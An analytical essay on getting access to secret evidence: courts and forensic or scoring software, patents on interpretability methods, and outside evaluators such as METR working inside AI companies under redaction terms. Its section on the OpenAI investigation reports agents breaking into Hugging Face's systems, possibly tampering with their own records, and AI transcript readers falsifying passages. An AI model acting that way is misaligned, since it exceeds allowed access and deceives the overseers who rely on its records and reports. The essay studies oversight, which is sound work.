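Most courts have sided with the developers. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code* lists 24 state cases in which the code came up. Courts ultimately refused access in 14, most recently in Georgia in February 2026. They granted it in two, *Pickett* and a Virginia case. In the other eight, they discussed the code when deciding whether to admit the evidence. The list doesn't include *United States v. Ellis*, in which a federal court also ordered disclosure.

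Past errors support using both methods of checking, since testing found STRmix's mistakes and code review found the breath-test bug and the missing DNA locations. The developers are right that code review can't replace testing, but that isn't an argument against a protective order, which allows an expert to do both. Wexler's argument is strongest when the defence has no commercial interest in the secret and the company can't name a safeguard it would accept.

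### When a secret score decides something about a person

In other cases, people wanted to know how a secret program had scored them. The courts' responses ranged from requiring a printed warning to ordering an explanation.

The weakest ruling was in Wisconsin. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the developer would not reveal how the program worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) rejected his appeal because other factors independently supported the sentence, and it did not order an inspection of the program.

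The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered that future COMPAS scores come with warnings that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, as Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports. The warnings give a judge reason to be careful but don't help the judge work out whether a particular score is wrong. The developer had said he didn't design COMPAS for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

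Teachers in Houston did better in court in 2017. Their school district used a secret program from the software company SAS to rate them by their pupils' test scores, and low ratings could cost them their jobs. The teachers' expert said nobody could verify a rating without SAS's equations, code and assumptions. The district couldn't check the ratings either. It had told teachers that correcting one mistake would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's rating.

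A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but did not order SAS to publish anything. He reasoned that if secret scores deny teachers a fair hearing, the remedy is for the district to stop using them, and SAS can keep its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify. The same approach could work for AI safety, with a government buyer refusing to rely on a closed detector instead of demanding its code.

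The EU Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

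The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that national law can't simply exclude trade secrets from this right.

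Under the ruling, a neutral body rather than the company decides what stays secret. However, the experiments on fairwashing show that an explanation of one decision is reliable only if the company is honest. The right also belongs only to individuals whom an automated decision significantly affects, so it does not give researchers a way to check a general claim that a model is safe.

### xAI and California's training-data law

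The newest dispute is about the model rather than a tool. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state three days before that date. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague.

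In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had the right to sue, but its property claim was too abstract. xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, according to LawAI. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

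Even if California wins, auditors will gain little, because a high-level summary would not let them search the training data as they did in the auditing games.

### How far forensic software resembles a tool for studying language models

The *Pickett* judges pointed out that a breath test can be checked against a blood test, while the likelihood ratio from DNA software has no true value to check it against. They thought this made access to the code more important. A classifier for weapons requests is like the breath test, and a detector for strategic deception is like the DNA software. The detector is even harder to check in one way, because laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures from known people, but confirmed strategic lies are scarce.

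Reading the code would also reveal less about an AI tool than about TrueAllele. TrueAllele's assumptions are in its 170,000 lines of code, while what a probe detects depends mostly on its trained weights. An expert with only the code might find a mistake like the one in Apollo's threshold, but could not tell whether the probe detects lying. A useful protective order would have to cover the probe's weights, its training data and the target model.

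Some problems carry over almost unchanged, such as validation by the developer and tests on an older version. Formal standards may not solve them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between standards and practice in audits of DNA software, and presents it as a warning for AI governance. Adams, a co-author, regularly testifies for the defence.

The biggest difference is legal leverage. Pickett could ask for the code because prosecutors were using its results against him, and a judge could exclude those results if the state refused. An outsider who doubts an AI company's safety claim usually can't make such a request without first having a lawsuit in which the claim matters, such as one over an injury or misleading advertising.

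## Patents on methods for analysing models

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date and only in the countries where it is in force. In return, the owner must explain how the invention works, and the patent office publishes the explanation. *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels*, an article by the international law firm CMS, calls this exchange the "patent bargain". Trade secrecy has no time limit and requires no publication, but unlike a patent, it gives no protection against a rival who finds the same method independently.

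A company that fears copying can publish a patented tool and still keep rivals from using it. This could help auditors because the method would be public, but they might need the owner's permission to run it.

### A patent on explaining credit scores

Equifax, a credit bureau, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit, which is harder when the score comes from a neural network. Equifax's *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* is an American patent on one solution. It is based on an international application filed in March 2016, so it should expire in March 2036 if Equifax keeps paying the fees.

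The numbered claims at the end of a patent define what other people may not do. Claim 17 covers a method in which a computer

1. retrieves data about a person or business from a database,
2. feeds the data to a neural network, which produces a risk score that is monotonic in every input,
3. calculates how much each input affected the score,
4. turns the results into codes that explain the score, and
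5. sends the score and the codes to a user's device for display.

"Monotonic" means that raising one input, with the others unchanged, can move the score in only one direction. Without this condition, an explanation such as "too many credit cards" could be wrong for someone whose score would improve with one more card.

Claim 18 defines the effect of an input as the difference between the best score and the score with the person's actual value. Claim 14, which covers a computer system, sets out one way to calculate it:

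impact of input i = f(best value of every input) − f(the same values, but the person's own value for i)

An auditor can tell from this formula alone that the impacts leave out any effect of inputs in combination. Suppose the best possible score is 850, and three missed payments alone would lower it to 760 and heavy card borrowing alone to 800. The impacts are 90 and 50 points, so missed payments come first in the explanation. But the network might give 650 to someone with both problems, 200 points below the best score. The two impacts add up to only 140 points, and the other 60 come from the combination. With more inputs, the formula could also rank them differently from one that starts at the person's real score.

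The claim is narrower than it might look, because someone infringes it only by carrying out every step. A lender that uses decision trees instead of a neural network falls outside its wording. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), a set of slides, mentions open-source software for building monotonic models, including a version of XGBoost, which uses decision trees. An auditor who calculates the impacts on a laptop and never sends anyone the codes doesn't carry out the last step. Searching a language model's activations for signs of lying is even further from what the claim covers.

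The patent's description is long but general. It explains how to group or cap the input data, and how to add or remove neurons or drop an input until every relationship is monotonic. It lists age, gender and income as possible inputs where the law allows them, but doesn't specify which ones Equifax uses. To check a real score, an auditor would also need the trained weights, the training data and the lender's cutoff score for approval.

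The patent may not match the current product. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) presented the third generation of Equifax's patented technology, which makes a network monotonic by eliminating "negative paths", presumably the routes along which an input pushes the score the wrong way. This seems to be a different procedure from adding and removing neurons. Equifax holds several patents in this area, so an auditor would first have to find out which one describes the version in use.

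### Applications and granted patents

Anyone can file a patent application, but its claims have little force until an examiner accepts them. The table gives the status of some filings on explaining or training neural networks.

| Applicant | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Monotonic networks with explanatory codes | US patents granted |
| Fraunhofer and TU Berlin | Layer-wise relevance propagation | European patent granted in 2021; US application published in 2018 |
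| FICO | Interpretable networks for credit scoring | Two US applications, one of them provisional |
| Zest AI, apparently | Dividing a model's score among its inputs | US application |
| Google | Small models that imitate larger ones | European application failed on appeal in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | US application, partly successful on appeal in 2025 |

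*Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025), a paper from the American credit-scoring company FICO, lists the company's two patent applications. One has a number beginning with 63, which marks it as provisional. The patent office does not examine provisional applications, which reserve a filing date for a year.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a widely used interpretability method. It shows which parts of an input led to a network's output, such as the patches of a tissue image behind the verdict "malignant". It starts from the output score and works backwards, and each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it. In the simplest version, neuron i receives

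R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj)·R_j

where a_i is the neuron's activation, w_ij is the weight connecting it to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2018), in *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks*, are the inventors in the American application, and the European grant appears in the European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021). The Fraunhofer researchers also offer software for the method, which Fraunhofer's *A look inside neural networks* describes as open source. So a company or institute can publish a tool's code and still hold a patent on the method.

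A patent claim that names a familiar method may be narrower than it looks. The application that seems to be Zest AI's, reproduced on USPTO.report, has claims that name SHAP and a similar published method, Integrated Gradients. These are dependent claims, which include everything in the claim they refer back to, so they would cover SHAP only as one step of the applicant's larger procedure. An auditor who only ran SHAP would not infringe them.

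It is hard to tell how much the large AI companies have patented in interpretability. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 patents for Anthropic, but that total seems to include published applications, and most of the filings concern networking, software and computer systems. OpenAI's early patents covered product features such as inserting text into a document. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design used in nearly all language models. Goodfire's terms for Silico protect its methods through ownership and confidentiality clauses, which require no patent filing. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so a search in December 2026 would miss most of what companies have filed since June 2025.

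Published research limits what anyone can still patent, because an invention must be new. When Anthropic published its training formula for the Claude autoencoders in May 2024, it prevented everyone else from patenting that formula later. Anthropic still had a year to file in the United States, but European law has no such general grace period.

There is no well-known case of a patent owner suing a safety researcher for analysing a model. Patent suits over AI are usually about commercial products. For example, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). However, court records don't include warning letters or cases where researchers chose another method to avoid trouble.

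### When an analysis method qualifies for a patent

Interpretability methods are mostly mathematics carried out by software, and patent law restricts claims to both. American courts ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive.

In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases rejected four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't patentable without an improvement to the machine learning itself.

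*Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025) was more favourable to applicants. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training one model on several tasks in turn while protecting the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A panel led by the director of the US patent office accepted that the method improved how the model worked and was therefore eligible for a patent, but it left in place a rejection for obviousness. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners, but it doesn't bind the courts.

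Under these two rulings, a claim on "using a linear probe to detect lying" would be at risk, since linear probes are standard and only the data would be new. A new method of training an autoencoder with less memory would have a better chance. Either claim could still face a difficult examination. In a file summarised by IPAuthor, probably for the Zest AI application, the examiner withdrew one rejection but did not accept the applicant's October 2025 arguments that the claims were eligible.

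The European Patent Office excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, but any claim that involves a piece of hardware avoids this exclusion. The harder requirement to meet is inventiveness, because examiners count only the features that contribute to the invention's "technical character". European law doesn't define "technical", but the term roughly covers engineering problems and leaves out problems in pure mathematics, business or language.

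Kohrs's *Neural network patentability before the European Patent Office* discusses a decision that the structure of a neural network isn't technical in itself. Bardehle Pagenberg's *Training distilled machine learning models* explains why Google's application on small models that imitate larger ones also failed. Google argued that the small model used fewer resources, but the appeal board replied that this was no achievement unless the small model also performed well, and the application gave no information on its performance.

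The UK Supreme Court moved British practice closer to the European approach in February 2026 with *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The applicant wanted a patent on a neural network that recommends music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The court held that a neural network is a computer program, whatever hardware runs it, but that the claim wasn't for a program "as such" because the network needs some hardware. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) sets out the new test.

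1. Work out what the claim means.
2. Ask whether it involves any hardware.
3. Remove the features that don't contribute to its technical character.
4. Decide whether what remains is new and inventive.

Almost any claim will pass the second step, so the third will decide most cases. The Supreme Court did not apply the third step to the recommendation system and sent the application back to the patent office. An examiner has since applied that step both before and after considering earlier inventions, with the same result. CMS, in its *UK patent practice note about search and examination*, expects a hearing soon. Examiners have been using the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), published in July.

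A deception probe would be a hard case under this test. The European Patent Office doesn't normally regard sorting texts by their content as a technical purpose, and an examiner might take the same view of sorting answers into honest and dishonest ones. The applicant could reply that the probe detects a fault in a machine. A claim in which the probe's alarm stops an AI agent from carrying out a command would probably have a better chance than one in which the alarm only informs a human reader.

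### How much a patent discloses

People who favour patents for audit purposes can cite European decisions that penalised insufficient disclosure. In 2020 an appeal board refused an application for a neural network that uses a blood pressure curve to estimate how much blood the heart pumps, partly because the applicant had not disclosed enough about the training data, according to Hagel's *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*. Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* (2024) reports that the European Patent Office revoked a granted patent because its description was insufficient, and that an appeal board confirmed the revocation in 2024.

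These decisions help an auditor less than they seem to. The applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it work, which may require describing suitable training data but seldom requires disclosing the dataset. Someone could follow the description, train a good detector, and still not know the error rate of the one the company uses. American law makes it easy to withhold the best settings. Inventors are supposed to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 a patent can't be invalidated for failing to do so.

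Patents also add little to public knowledge when a company already publishes its research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described their autoencoders in papers, which are usually clearer than patents and appear sooner. The disclosure argument therefore matters most for methods that a company would otherwise keep secret, but companies have reason not to patent those, because infringement is hard to detect. If a rival used a patented probe on its own servers, the owner would probably never find out, and would have shown competitors how the method works for little benefit. Secrecy is therefore the better choice for many internal tools, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

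A patent does help an auditor in one way, by disclosing the method. Once the application is published, the method is no longer a trade secret, and the auditor knows enough about it to ask specifically for the weights, data and threshold.

### Whether auditors need permission

An American auditor who carries out every step of a valid patent claim needs a licence, even for research. The leading case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, had run a laser laboratory at Duke and owned patents covering some of its equipment. The university kept using the equipment after he left, and he sued.

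Duke relied on an old exemption for experiments. The appeals court said this exemption protects only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". It doesn't protect work that furthers an institution's legitimate business, which for a university includes research and teaching, whether or not the university makes a profit. A university laboratory that audits AI models would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, and a paid evaluator would not qualify. A patent owner can't stop evaluators working for the US government from using a patented method, but can claim compensation from the government.

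European exemptions are wider. The Unified Patent Court agreement, which covers most EU countries, permits private non-commercial use and experiments "relating to the subject-matter of the patented invention". British law has similar wording. Such wording protects experiments on an invention more clearly than experiments that use it as a tool. A researcher who tests whether layer-wise relevance propagation gives correct explanations is studying the invention. A consultant who uses the same method to audit a hospital's diagnostic software is probably just using it, and may need a licence.

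Patents, especially in the United States, are most likely to restrict commercial auditors, whom companies hire to check safety claims. The risk seems small now. Most of the standard methods were published before anyone could patent them, and researchers have used Google's transformer design for years without being sued for it. The risk would grow if companies started to patent improvements that auditors can't easily do without.

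### Open licences and patent pledges

An open licence for a tool doesn't always include the right to use patented methods in it. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, each contributor of code also grants users a free, permanent licence to any of the contributor's own patents that the contribution would infringe. A user who sues, alleging that the software infringes a patent, loses this patent licence.

The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. It permits anyone to "use" and "deal in" the software without restriction, which some lawyers argue implies a patent licence, but the wording is open to dispute. Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, has an MIT licence. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope's trained weights under a Creative Commons licence, which expressly excludes patent rights.

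A software licence can't grant rights to a patent that somebody else owns. For example, Meta's interpretability library, Captum, includes layer-wise relevance propagation, but Meta can't license Fraunhofer's patent on it. An auditor who wants to use the method commercially in Europe would have to ask Fraunhofer for permission or use a version that Fraunhofer has released on suitable terms.

Some companies have promised not to use their patents aggressively. In 2013 Google pledged not to sue users or developers of open-source software unless they attacked first, but the pledge covers only the patents Google listed. Google also helped to found the LOT Network, whose members automatically get a licence to one another's patents if a company that exists mainly to sue over patents acquires them.

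OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, but it made exceptions for people who bring or threaten claims against it and for those whose activities harm the company or its users. A safety researcher whose report embarrassed OpenAI might wonder whether that counts as harm. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising not to enforce its patents against anyone testing a model's safety. Other companies would lose little by making the same promise, since the testers wouldn't be using the method in a competing product.

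## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, and who controls what they publish

Outsiders can rarely make an AI company show them its evidence without a lawsuit. Those who have seen the most did so at the company's invitation, after agreeing to terms that usually let the company remove material from what they publish.

Some of these outsiders are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Many of the published examples come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models.

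### From invitation to publication

The company chooses the evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and for independence, which means that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for these assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can do without a company's money, but it still needs the company's permission to work inside it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers.

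The two sides then settle the scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI decided which dates an outside team could investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the team's work on seven specific questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. By contrast, OpenAI describes some of the outside testing of its models, including GPT-5, as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods.

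Outside evaluators' access ranges from a single document to the company's internal systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. Evaluators with this much access have to accept confidentiality rules. METR, for example, limits details of an unreleased model to the researchers who work on it.

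Evaluators often write a private draft first. In the four-company exercise, METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A private draft can include evidence that the public will never see, and it lets the company correct mistakes and supply missing data before anyone relies on the conclusions.

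The company's review usually covers more than secrets. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues feedback that led them to correct errors and to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. Some of those changes probably improved it, but a reader who checks what the company removed won't learn about a change of emphasis.

Next, the company can redact the report as far as the contract allows. (American state laws give companies a similar power over some of the safety documents they must publish.) METR then publishes the report and states briefly at the top what rights the company had and whether it used them.

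### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff got company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

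OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The table compares these agreements with the terms of three earlier engagements.

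| Engagement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published in October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto, narrow redactions |
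| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More than over METR |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Transcripts, messages and staff | Could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| OpenAI's four assessors, terms announced in November | Whatever the agreed scope requires | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

A company's veto over publication makes the published reviews less reliable as evidence, even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reader who believes this still doesn't know whether a harsher review would have appeared. The published reviews could be a favourable selection from all those written, as when a company tests 20 detectors and publishes the best result. There is no sign that Anthropic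 has suppressed any reviews, and METR has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's complaints included the small sample and loose questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence.

When a company can't veto a report, the wording of the redaction clause matters most. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact "any non-public information" could in principle let the company remove almost all of a report. METR's main protection is its right to tell readers that the company redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

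An evaluator can also assess a company's redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. This helps readers more than a notice that text is missing, because someone who has read the text can tell them whether the reasons for withholding it are sound.

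OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter as much as its right to redact. A critical report is of limited use to customers if it appears months after they started relying on the model. A fixed limit on delays would help, with an exception for security flaws the company hasn't yet repaired.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have desks on site and daily access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. American bank examiners can also demand documents and changes, though most of what they find stays confidential. METR can publish its conclusions but can't require the company to do anything.

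### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the hardest test of these arrangements so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors may have little time to find and fix problems.

METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time employees from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also provided measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free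 tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain.

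Anthropic let METR share these conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Anthropic, the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

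The main evidence that remained public was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, as possible reasons for the difference.

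Readers can see the public part of the argument and its weaknesses. The redacted part is harder to evaluate than a missing number would be, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as its honesty in reporting it.

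This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to METR's estimate. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The public confidence interval includes values above and below two, so a reader needs the evidence that Anthropic removed in order to judge whether the company has crossed the threshold.

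Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic had said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company amended the filing to say that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

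The evaluators also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

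METR published that criticism in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody without inside access could have found the difference between the two versions, however carefully they read the public one. This is probably the strongest argument for embedded evaluation in the episode, and the redactions did not remove it.

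Anthropic has a stronger reason to redact here than it would for most safety evidence. A detailed account of how the company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and faster progress is the risk that METR was assessing. But the same information is commercially valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it made the redactions. Outside readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or a lead over competitors.

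One remedy is to show the full report to people who don't compete with Anthropic. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for it, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the idea. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, and particularly regretted losing METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, but still thought the report worth having on these terms. Legislators could read the evidence in private, much as an expert reads source code under a protective order. They would need technical advice, because even the researchers who collected the evidence disagreed about parts of it.

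### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's work on the Hugging Face incident was much smaller. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to settle these questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for another two days and provided a fuller set of transcripts.

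This is how a private draft should work, because if the team had published after the first visit, it would have relied on data it didn't yet understand. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend the visit, and the team praised the company for doing so. An agreement could instead give evaluators the right to ask for more data and to report any refusal.

The seven questions included what order events happened in, how the agents worked together, how they reasoned about taking part and whether they had tampered with their own records. The team called its answers preliminary. It had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. But it had no access to the main model, so it could not rerun a situation with one detail changed to find out what had caused the behaviour.

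The team could not read that many long transcripts in the time available, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts the team checked contained small passages that the agents had falsified, and some relevant activity was missing from the data.

OpenAI's redactions were lighter than Anthropic's. The team's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the team included marked paraphrases of others. OpenAI also removed some numbers. The team said that, apart from what it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. OpenAI's own report was outside the agreed scope, and the team did not see it before publication, so the two reports can't be taken as confirming each other.

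In a footnote, the team acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with the companies and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an incident. It admitted that this informal pressure had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR accepted about $400,000 of free model use for this investigation, but the need for future invitations is likely to influence it more. A law requiring companies to admit investigators would remove much of that pressure.

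### Leaks, and how METR tries to prevent them

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence." Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take information to rivals.

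Reuters reported that the negotiators discussed two safeguards: letting company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Observers would make theft harder, but they could also make staff less candid in interviews. Evaluators need to be able to talk to staff alone if they want to hear about problems that managers have played down.

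The second safeguard is reasonable for individuals but would have serious drawbacks if applied to whole organisations. METR had people at both Anthropic and OpenAI on 15 and 16 August. If the rule had covered all of METR, METR would have had to give up one of the two investigations. An organisation with access to only one company would also find it difficult to compare companies, as METR did in its four-company report.

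Someone with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Better security can't solve that problem, because the dispute is then about what the evaluator may publish, not what might leak.

METR has fairly strict rules against accidental leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among people who know which company made it. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions and learn that even confirming METR has no access to something can reveal information by elimination. METR keeps a log of slips, restricts logins to approved devices and has outside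 experts advise on its security.

Some of these rules also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. METR tells them not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They should also avoid broad statements outside METR's official communications, such as that no laboratory has a model close to being able to do some task. An employee who knows from non-public information that a company's statement is misleading therefore has to wait for a formal report, which the company may be able to redact.

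The companies' fears have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they collect secrets from several companies, but that is a reason to fund their security rather than to withhold findings from readers.

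### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the current debate about auditing starts in the wrong place, because auditors can verify only precise claims and AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague. There is also no settled method for measuring the risk. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves.

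She gives several reasons. Companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle safety problems, which they find hard to discuss in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could choose an evaluator that was too friendly.

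Cotra's first reason, that competitors should learn from the evidence, conflicts with Anthropic's decision to redact evidence because competitors could learn from it. For most safety work, the two positions are compatible. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help a rival prevent accidents without helping it train a stronger model, though attackers might benefit from some details. Evidence about the speed of AI research is different, since the facts that reveal the risk may also reveal how to speed it up. Cotra accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions. Her argument is much stronger for an investigation like the one at OpenAI than for the one at Anthropic.

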